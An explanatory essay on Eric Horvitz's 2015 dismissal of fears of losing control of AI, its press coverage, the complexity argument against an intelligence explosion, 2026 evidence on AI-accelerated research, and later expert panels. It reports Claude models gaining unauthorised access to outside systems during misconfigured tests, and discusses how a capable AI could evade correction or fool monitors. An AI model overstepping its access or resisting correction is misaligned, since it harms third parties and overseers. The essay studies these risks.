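# Eric Horvitz's 2015 dismissal of fears of losing control of AI

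## What did Horvitz say in January 2015, and what was he answering?

In January 2015 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who ran the main laboratory of Microsoft Research, said in a video that he did not expect people to lose control of artificial intelligence (AI): "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." BBC News reported the remark on 28 January in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned in the preceding months that it might happen, and news outlets in cities including Dublin and Dhaka contrasted Horvitz's view with theirs. Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, sided with Musk in the same week.

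Horvitz spoke as an insider who held a doctorate and a medical degree from Stanford and had been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He was also behind a new series of expert studies at Stanford, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which The Stanford Daily covered that same week in *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015).

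Horvitz studied decisions under uncertainty. In a Microsoft blog post, he described the problem as how a reasoning system with limited memory, information and time can still make the best available choice. Researchers call this bounded rationality. His work led to applications in medical diagnosis and traffic prediction, and to an automated assistant outside his office door. The AAAI gave him its Feigenbaum Prize for this research, and the video marked the award. Despite his background in uncertainty, he gave no probability or date for his forecast.

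### The terms of the dispute

"Loss of control" still has no settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared the definitions in research papers, draft laws and international statements. They found that some require an AI more intelligent than any human, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. The definitions also differ on whether people could ever regain control, but all describe a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems.

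Horvitz had in mind a particular version of this fear, which he had described the year before in *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo that laid out topics for AI100. The memo had a separate entry on "loss of control of AI systems", which described speculation that people might lose control through "the rise of superintelligences that do not act in accordance with human wishes". A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The memo mentioned that superintelligences could arise through slow and insidious refinement or through a much faster process that some writers call an intelligence explosion.

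The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than its makers could. The better machine could do the same in turn, and ability would then rise very fast, with humans contributing less at each step. The argument's weak points are its assumptions that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to reach, and that nothing outside the design process, such as the need for computing power, experiments or money, holds it back. The question at issue in 2015 was whether people could still control such machines, which is separate from Good's conclusion about speed.

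### The warnings

Hawking's case rested on Good's argument. He made it at length in May 2014 in an Independent article headlined *Stephen Hawking*, written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged so that it computes better than a human brain, and cited Good for the idea that superhuman machines could keep improving their own design. They said such technology might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers and manipulate political leaders. In the short term, they wrote, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

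They called an explosive transition possible but did not estimate how likely it was. They complained that people were neglecting the problem. If an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would simply reply that we'd leave the lights on, yet people were treating AI in roughly this way. They could name only a handful of non-profit institutes doing serious research on the problem.

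Hawking made the remark that drew headlines in December, when a BBC reporter asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to communicate. The system relied on a simple form of AI to suggest his next words. Hawking praised such primitive forms but said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He reasoned that a machine that matched or surpassed humans could redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not keep up.

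The same article quoted an optimist, Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time" but admitted that nobody could know what would happen once a machine exceeded human intelligence. He was much more guarded than Horvitz was eight weeks later.

Musk had told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). He referred to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. "Didn't work out," Musk added. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quoted his remark that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. Musk wanted governments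 to regulate the technology.

Unlike Hawking, Musk offered no mechanism, but the demon story implies that people who summon dangerous things tend to trust their own precautions. This point applies directly to Horvitz's answer, which relied on precautions.

### What he said

Horvitz described the worry as "the long-term prospect that we lose control of certain kinds of intelligences" and said that he fundamentally did not think it would happen. He predicted that people would be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems into use, and that machine intelligence would eventually bring "incredible benefits" in science, education, economics and daily life.

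Horvitz was speaking of the long term and of "certain kinds" of intelligences, which fits the superintelligence entry in his memo much better than it fits a faulty car or a crashed program. He did not call such machines impossible, and he did not dispute Good's argument or Hawking's point about speed. The only apparent reason he gave for his forecast was his prediction that people will be proactive. He did not explicitly connect the two, so the link is an inference from the order of his sentences and the lack of any other support in the statement. If that reading is right, Horvitz was mainly confident in the people who build and release AI. His forecast could then fail because developers were careless or rushed, even if he was right about the technology.

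Horvitz didn't explain "very proactive" in the video, but the blog post gives some detail. In it he urged people to "remain vigilant about assessing and continuing to address potential risks and rough edges", and gave the near-term examples of AI that steers cars or controls surgical robots. He wrote that such systems must resist hacking and must behave safely and in line with human goals in situations that nobody foresaw. He hoped to achieve this through formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires), good software engineering and new research on safety, and added that "there is much work to be done". These are also control problems, though each involves a single machine, and Horvitz treated them as unsolved. He was more confident about the larger and more distant problem of controlling AI, though he had less evidence about it.

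Horvitz was also more confident in the video than in his 2014 memo. In the memo he asked of uncontrollable superintelligence, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?", and what research might make them less likely. He allowed that studies might show the feared outcomes to be infeasible, or might instead produce guidance for avoiding them. No such study appeared between the memo and the video. The occasion may explain the difference, since a prize interview invites opinions more than a research agenda does. Even so, the memo is the better guide to what Horvitz thought he knew.

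BBC News also reported that Horvitz expected AI to be "the next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" among the big technology companies. He said the voice assistants of the day, Microsoft's Cortana, Apple's Siri and Google Now, had already started the competition, and he expected it to intensify research and investment. More than a quarter of his laboratory's attention and resources already went to AI. He apparently saw no conflict between this race and the very proactive care he forecast in releasing the results. Others would see a conflict, since a company that stops to check its system may lose ground to one that does not.

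The evidence for what Horvitz said about consciousness is thin. BBC News wrote that he thought AI systems could achieve consciousness, but did not quote him. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* turned this into a belief that machine intelligence "will reach a human-level consciousness", a stronger claim because it makes consciousness certain and puts it at a human level. In the memo, Horvitz had only listed machine consciousness among the questions that philosophers ask. Consciousness matters little for the dispute, because a machine could escape human control without being conscious. Hawking's argument about self-redesign did not depend on consciousness either, although the BBC's January report described the machines he feared as "conscious".

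The third was privacy, which Horvitz did admit worried him. AI can draw deep inferences about a person by combining harmless-looking data, such as public tweets. He thought that AI could also supply the remedy. A service could work out which data it most needed from its whole population of users and limit the intrusion on each one, so that a user might face, say, a one in 10,000 chance that anyone ever looked at a query. People would then worry about it as little as they worry about lightning. He put a number on this vague fear and proposed a system to keep that number low, but he offered no comparable number for loss of control.

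The BBC page also has a clip of Horvitz talking to its reporter Leo Kelion, next to the passage on privacy. That clip is probably why people sometimes mistake the famous sentence for an answer in a BBC interview. BBC News and ITPro both say his comments came from the prize video, and Horvitz's blog post links to a video interview on the future of AI.

### How the headlines hardened it

Horvitz's claim became broader as people repeated it. The BBC's full headline kept the words "out of control", but a shorter version, "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief", was circulating on Twitter by 28 January, where Prowse (2015) shared it. This is a different claim, because people could survive losing control of AI systems, and people in full control of AI could use it to kill. In the words that the press quoted, Horvitz spoke about control and did not mention death or extinction.

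A day later the BBC reporter Kevin Rawlinson summarised the position again, writing that Horvitz "fundamentally" did not see AI as a threat (Rawlinson, 2015). Horvitz had used that adverb, but Rawlinson applied it to a much broader statement, which was hard to reconcile with a blog post about hacked surgical robots. The Dhaka site Banglanews24 repeated the wording on 30 January in *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* (2015). The Week's *Bill Gates* later reported that Horvitz "fundamentally" did not believe that AI presented any great risks.

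Other outlets also overstated his role. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* described him as head of the whole research organisation. So did the Guardian, whose original text survives in The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI ‘will not end human race’*. The Guardian later corrected its article, since Peter Lee headed Microsoft Research and Horvitz ran the laboratory at Redmond. The mistake made a researcher's opinion look like a company's position. However, the Guardian's article was the one that quoted the blog post on vigilance, so anyone who read past the headline could find the qualification.

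### Gates's reply and a shared letter

On 28 January Gates answered questions from the public on Reddit. One user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Gates ignored the question about encryption, as Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* noted, but wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs before they became superintelligent, which he said should be good if people managed it well. He thought that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He said he agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned".

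Reporters presented this as a rebuke of Horvitz. Crowe (2015), in *Bill Gates*, set the two quotations one after the other and wrote that Gates's stance contradicted Microsoft's research chief. But neither the question nor Gates's answer mentioned Horvitz, and Gates had taken the same position a week earlier. In an interview of 21 January, excerpted in a forum thread titled *Bill Gates*, he placed himself closer to Musk than to "the Google camp" while rejecting any call to stop or slow down AI research. Gates and Horvitz did disagree, but less than the headlines suggested. Gates was saying that the danger deserved concern, while Horvitz was saying that the bad outcome would not happen. Someone could consistently hold both views, for instance by expecting the concern to prompt the work that prevents the outcome.

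Gates has since become less patient with voluntary precautions. In August 2026 he told an interviewer that he wanted mandatory reviews of any AI system that could help someone start a pandemic. He replied "No, thanks!" to the idea that the industry might regulate itself (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He was discussing human misuse of AI, a separate danger from AI escaping human control, but his objection applies to any forecast that relies on developers to be careful voluntarily.

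In January 2015 the two sides had more in common than the coverage suggested. On 11 January, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 researchers had signed a letter about the future of the field. Horvitz, Hawking and Musk were among those first signers. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group whose scientific advisory board included Hawking and Musk, and The Register (2015) described it as a call for "greater caution". HuffPost UK cited the letter against Horvitz, as evidence of the alarm he was supposedly dismissing. The AAAI's magazine printed a list of signatories in order of signing in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Russell was first, Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, was second, and Horvitz was third, ahead of Musk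 and Hawking. Horvitz and Dietterich had just written an essay together on the benefits and risks of AI. Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time the magazine went to press.

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mild. It begins with the field's recent successes and predicts that AI's influence on society will grow. It then recommends more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This work should draw on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer security and formal methods, and an attached document lists problems that researchers could start on at once. As a precedent, the letter cites the AAAI's 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, which Horvitz had commissioned as the society's president and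 co-chaired. The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, nor does it call for a slowdown or the regulation that Musk wanted.

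## Why did he think humans would keep control of AI?

Horvitz gave almost no reasons in the prize video, but he had just given some in an essay written with Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. The Computing Community Consortium, a group that promotes computing research, announced the essay on its blog on 26 January 2015, two days before the BBC's report. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) noted that "several luminaries" had spoken publicly of a threat to humanity's future. They answered that doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", but named three risks they took seriously: programming errors, cyberattacks, and machines that carry out badly worded commands literally.

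In October they published a revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), as a Viewpoint, or opinion column, in Communications of the ACM. It dropped the science-fiction sentence and listed five risks, two of them new to the list. One was shared autonomy, where control passes quickly between a person and a machine, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing. The January essay had discussed such handovers but had not counted them as a separate risk. The other new risk was the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

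The Viewpoint also asked for "deeper study" of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control". It said that if researchers found a significant risk, they would have to develop safety practices to remove or reduce it. The authors wrote that computer scientists should keep investigating loss of control even if they considered the risks "very small and far in the future". Microsoft's writer picked out that sentence when the Viewpoint appeared (Linn, in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*). "Even if" doesn't show whether the authors believed the risks were that small and distant or only allowed for the possibility. They probably believed it, since they went on to call near-term problems more important. As in the video, they gave no figure for "very small" and no date for "far".

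### Computational complexity

The Viewpoint's main argument against an intelligence explosion, made in one sentence, is that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

Dietterich (2015) spelled out the argument in another essay that year, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that virtually all interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard, including proving theorems, finding the best strategy in a game and working out the structure of a molecule. He explained that, on current understanding, the computation needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with its size.

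Suppose a machine has to design its successor by making n yes-or-no decisions, and can do no better than try all 2ⁿ combinations. A computer that checks a trillion combinations a day (about 2⁴⁰) can handle 40 decisions in a day. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle only 50, because a thousand is about 2¹⁰. Another thousandfold increase raises the number to 60. If designing better AI is like this, Good's chain of ever better machines would be hard to sustain, because huge gains in computing power would produce only small gains in what the next machine can work out.

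Other computer scientists used the same argument. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, reported that Michael Littman of Brown University made a version of it in Live Science that week, citing Moore's law and the difficulty of the problems associated with human intelligence.

The weakness in this argument is that exponential computing time applies to the worst case, when a machine needs a perfect answer and has nothing to guide its search. Practical software usually avoids this. The January essay praised navigation systems for cutting through "the complexity of millions of routes". A driver who passes 40 junctions and can go two ways at each has about a trillion possible routes, but many of them pass through the same junctions, so the software only has to remember the best way to each one. Finding the best route for a delivery round with many stops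 is NP-hard, but companies plan such rounds every day because they accept a good route.

Dietterich knew this, and wrote that progress in algorithms generally comes from finding a "simplifying structure" that avoids exponential growth. An intelligence explosion would require a machine to keep finding such structures. He added that one might hope people had already found all the useful ones, but few engineers or computer scientists would claim their research had reached its limits.

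Even where the limits hold, they may be far above human ability. They apply to brains as well as computers, and nothing in complexity theory implies that people are close to them. A machine could become too clever for anyone to supervise long before it reached its limits. The 2ⁿ example also measures only the number of decisions, not their value, and ten more good decisions might make a machine much better.

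The Viewpoint conceded that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility deeply, and that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". It also noted that an autonomous system in charge of weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent. So the complexity argument, even if it succeeds, rules out only one way of losing control.

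Dietterich gave the fullest version of the complexity argument, but he ended up relying on human precautions. He broke an intelligence explosion into four steps that a system would have to repeat: running experiments, discovering simplifying structures, designing new machines and algorithms that use them, and giving those creations autonomy and resources. He considered only the last step dangerous, but he wrote that with enough repetition "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He was firmer in a video for Communications of the ACM, where he saw "no reason to expect" a threshold beyond which intelligence would suddenly take off. He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on to its creations. He thought this was easy in practice, because engineers do it whenever they test a new device.

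### What AI has done for AI research

Dietterich's third step is no longer hypothetical. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, placed staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

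The public part of the case relies mostly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The rest of the case is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which is the finding that matters most for the complexity argument. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

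In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee who had no part in the assessment, guessed that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much labour. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the labour needed further.

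On these figures, ten times the labour produces twice the progress. Returns diminish, as Dietterich and Horvitz expected, but much less sharply than in the 2ⁿ example. Cotra thought that progress could still compound very quickly, because better models would supply even more labour.

Others doubt that AI caused most of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this cuts AI's share to less than half. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes that began in 2024, suggested that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step, and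 nobody credited AI assistance for that.

Google DeepMind's evidence is also mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if AI does a lot of the work but each advance takes more work than the last.

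Neither company's results show whether an explosion will happen. Doubling the pace of progress for a year isn't enough, because an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that for this to happen, better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research, and the research has to improve AI enough to speed up the next round, all without faster growth in computing power. He thought METR's finding ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold AI research back, but that the shortage could still slow it later. He concluded that it "still could go either way". Google's finding is also inconclusive, because a company might see no speed-up for many reasons other than complexity.

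The 2026 evidence weakens the argument as Horvitz and Dietterich used it, as a theoretical reason to doubt self-improving AI. A partial form of self-improvement, with people still in charge, now seems to operate at one leading company, and the theoretical limits have not visibly slowed it. This is not direct evidence about whether people will keep control, but faster progress leaves them less time to work out how.

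### The Sorcerer's Apprentice

Dietterich and Horvitz saw runaway AI much as Goethe's poem presents the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. Their example was a self-driving car whose passenger asks to get to the airport as quickly as possible. In the January version, the car drove at 300 mph and ran over pedestrians, and in the October version it drove at 125 mph. In both, the fault lay with people who had failed to instruct the machine correctly, which Dietterich and Horvitz called "not a new problem".

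They proposed that AI systems should work out what people intend instead of obeying them literally, and should check whether most people would find the requested behaviour normal or reasonable. The systems should also monitor themselves. The Viewpoint described a second process that compares what the system does with what its designer intended, and steps in or raises an alarm when the two differ. A system should also know when to stop and "ask for directions", and always be open to feedback.

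In January the authors put out-of-control superintelligence in the same category as the speeding car. A critic on an internet forum objected that they had not addressed the idea that superintelligence makes control a different, harder kind of problem. The critic also thought they contradicted themselves by calling the problem old while relying on solutions, such as common sense and dependable self-monitoring, that were "hopelessly beyond the current state of the art". The critic suspected they did not believe in superintelligence and imagined only a long series of slightly better Siris.

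The critic was too pessimistic about common sense, since today's language models have no trouble with the airport request. The other objection is stronger, although the critic did not say why control should become a different, harder kind of problem. One reason is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist understands a victim's wishes very well. A system with the wrong goals might infer its owners' intentions perfectly and use that knowledge to avoid correction. A monitor built with the same technology might share the system's faults. People can also give useful feedback only on work they can judge, and judging it becomes harder once a machine is much better at the work than they are. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car and try again, but people might not get a second try with a superintelligence that resisted them.

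Other commenters defended the authors. One said the critic's original excerpt was misleading because it stopped mid-paragraph, just before the authors wrote that there was still "a great deal of work to do". Another noted that both authors' signatures appeared near the top of the open letter. The critic replied that they had still written the science-fiction sentence, and that no mainstream academic was working on how to control a superintelligence. A defender answered that specialist work on the problem was quickly becoming mainstream.

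Dietterich and Horvitz did want more safety research, as their defenders said. But that does not answer the objection, because they never explained in the January essay why remedies for a car would work on something cleverer than its makers. In the October version they moved a little towards the critic's position. They described "many", rather than all, of the superintelligence scenarios as variations on the apprentice's mistake, and they asked for deeper study, which might show whether the remedies would work on a superintelligence.

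### Careful developers

Both arguments depend on people taking precautions, which the essays present as a duty. The January essay told developers not to put AI in charge of potentially dangerous systems until they could offer "a high degree of assurance" that it would behave safely. In the video, Horvitz predicted that people would take precautions, but he did not explain what would make developers do so.

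Horvitz's prediction can be tested against what developers do. If he was right, they will look for problems before anyone is hurt, publish what they find even when it embarrasses them, and hold back when they cannot show that a system is safe. It would count against him if they found problems late, sounded more confident in public than in private, or avoided serious harm only because their systems were too weak to cause it.

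Anthropic offers evidence on both sides. Its 186-page risk report of August 2026 raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to a blogger's account in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Publishing these findings suggests that the company is not careless, though a very careful company would have found the gap sooner.

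In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and only secondarily because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

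This is a problem for Horvitz's forecast, because METR attributed the present safety mostly to what the models cannot yet do, and much less to anyone's precautions. That kind of safety shrinks as models improve, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before.

METR also criticized how Anthropic reported that acceleration. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress as a warning threshold, and in August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic admitted in the private version that it was "plausible" it had exceeded the threshold, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one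 of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought that it already had.

Developers' handling of accidents is similarly mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests were misconfigured and the models were online. These were cases of bad instructions, much as Dietterich and Horvitz had imagined, and nothing stopped the models before they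 got in. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases in July. It missed the fourth, from January, and later widened the search to 481 million transcripts. OpenAI also publishes reports of misbehaviour by its own agents, including one linked in the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, and committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it evaluates, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR's willingness to criticise the company counts against the worry about social ties. The lack of authority is a bigger problem for Horvitz's forecast, because METR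 can tell Anthropic that its precautions are inadequate but cannot make it wait until they improve.

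## What have the expert studies he started concluded about losing control?

Horvitz has started two expert studies that examined fears about AI's future. The first was the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which the open letter of January 2015 cited as a precedent. The second is AI100, whose panels published reports in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The early groups doubted that people would lose control of AI, and the later ones have been more worried. Each group stated its main conclusion on this point in only a sentence or two, so the exact wording matters.

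### The AAAI panel

Horvitz convened the panel as the AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The AAAI asked the members to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". It also asked them to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave. The members included Dietterich, who wrote the January essay with Horvitz six years later.

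Horvitz later said the panel had three groups. One studied near-term opportunities and concerns, another studied the more speculative long-term outcomes, and the third studied the legal and ethical problems of machines that can perceive, learn, reason and act. The groups met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975, but the AI researchers proposed no comparable limits on their own work.

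Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems, but did not quantify it. The panel advised researchers to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the forms it might take.

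It is hard to reconcile this advice with the reassurance. If researchers still had to work out what an intelligence explosion was, they had little basis for telling the public that it was unlikely. Their scepticism was easier to defend as a judgement about the AI of 2009, when programs still struggled to recognise everyday objects in photographs, but that defence only holds while AI remains weak.

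In later slides about the panel, Selman reported that many researchers' sentiment had changed within five years. In that time, neural networks had begun to recognise images and speech far better than earlier methods. The change in sentiment does not show that these researchers had come to expect a loss of control. But five years from the interim report is 2014, so by Selman's account the consensus was already weakening when Horvitz made his forecast in January 2015.

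A 2012 book on the singularity (the intelligence explosion and its aftermath) reprinted the interim report (Horvitz and Selman (2012), in *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*). A commenter in the same chapter, more relaxed than the panel's critics, wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity because more and more people would get involved, "mostly for happy reasons". Horvitz later made a similar prediction, that people would be "very proactive". More people have become involved, but many of them are racing to build the technology, which neither prediction accounts for.

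### A study meant to last a century

According to AI100's website, the AAAI panel's questions proved too large for a single study, so Horvitz proposed a hundred-year programme. Stanford accepted it in 2014, and Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funded it with a gift to the university. Its stated goals include "guidance on proactive efforts", so AI100 is itself a small example of the foresight Horvitz was counting on, although it can only advise.

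A standing committee runs the study and frames the questions. Every five years or so, it recruits a separate panel to write a report. The committee invites the panel's chair and then helps the chair choose the other members, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021). Horvitz sat on the first standing committee but not on the panels that wrote the 2016 and 2021 reports, so their conclusions are evidence of what a group of well-informed people thought at the time, not of what he believed.

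Horvitz had a more direct influence through his 2014 memo, written before the prize video. Its 18 topics included "Loss of control of AI systems", along with privacy, law, economics, warfare and criminal uses of AI. The safety of autonomous systems was a separate topic, so Horvitz was not using "loss of control" as a general term for accidents.

Horvitz asked how an uncontrollable superintelligence might arise. He also wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". As in 2009, he treated public fear as a problem in its own right, one that studies and better communication might ease. To answer the memo's questions, a panel would have had to trace the possible routes to a loss of control and judge whether anything would block them.

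### What the first two panels concluded

The first panel's 17 members, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They reasoned that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future.

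The panel's claim is much weaker than Horvitz's. He had said that people would not lose control in the long term, whereas the panel said only that no threat was imminent and looked no further than 2030. The panel could be right even if Horvitz is wrong, because the danger could arrive later. The panel's reasoning also has a gap, since an AI agent with no self-sustaining goals of its own can still cause trouble while pursuing a goal that a person has just given it.

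Elsewhere in the report, the panel wrote more boldly that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell, who had written the 2014 article with Hawking, objected in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought this was the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called AI at or above the human level impossible, and he complained that they gave no argument for it. Russell may have read too much into the sentence, since the panel wrote "probably" and was talking about film robots, but his complaint about the missing argument is fair. The panel made the claim in passing, yet it matters a great deal, because nobody has to worry about controlling superhuman machines if they are impossible.

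For the first study, the standing committee considered a survey of AI's subfields, or a study of one technology or one use. It chose life in cities because AI's effects would not arrive separately from one another or from other changes in society. It narrowed the subject to a typical North American city, partly because cities differ widely around the world and partly because a first panel could cover only a limited amount. The members covered eight areas, including transport, health care, education and employment. According to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021), the reports were also meant to let people who work closely in the field counter outside perceptions and hype.

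These reasons justify studying near-term uses, but a panel that examines self-driving cars and hospital software up to 2030 will learn little about whether people could control a superintelligence. The aim of countering hype makes this worse, because readers may take "we found no imminent threat" to mean "we looked into the long-term threat and found nothing". Horvitz had asked in his memo for an inquiry into the long-term threat.

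The organisers did respond to a different criticism. Michael Littman, who chaired the second panel, told The Brown Daily Herald that some people had found that the first report did not include enough diverse perspectives. The first panel had worked to a shortened timetable, which made it harder to recruit widely. Stone, by then on the standing committee, said the new panel had to include "a large variety of perspectives". Its 17 members included specialists in law, philosophy and the social sciences.

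The committee also changed the method. According to AI100's 2021 report, the committee took up Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. It gave the 2021 panel 12 "standing questions" that later panels could answer again, and asked the panel to reflect on what had changed since the first report. One standing question was about the most pressing dangers of AI. The 2016 panel had no such question, so some of the difference between the first two reports may come from the committee's questions rather than a change in expert opinion.

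In that 2021 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, the panel wrote that as AI systems become more capable and more fully part of society's infrastructure, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". This was a clear change of tone from 2016, even though the panel's chair, Littman, had argued against doomsday fears in Live Science in January 2015.

But the sentence is about the implications of losing control, which can become more serious even if the likelihood stays the same. The panel did not say that losing control had become more likely. It also tied its concern to society's growing dependence on AI, which does not require superintelligence. People could be unable to switch off a fairly ordinary system because too much else relied on it. So the panel did not directly contradict Horvitz's forecast about "certain kinds of intelligences", though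 it identified another way for people to lose control.

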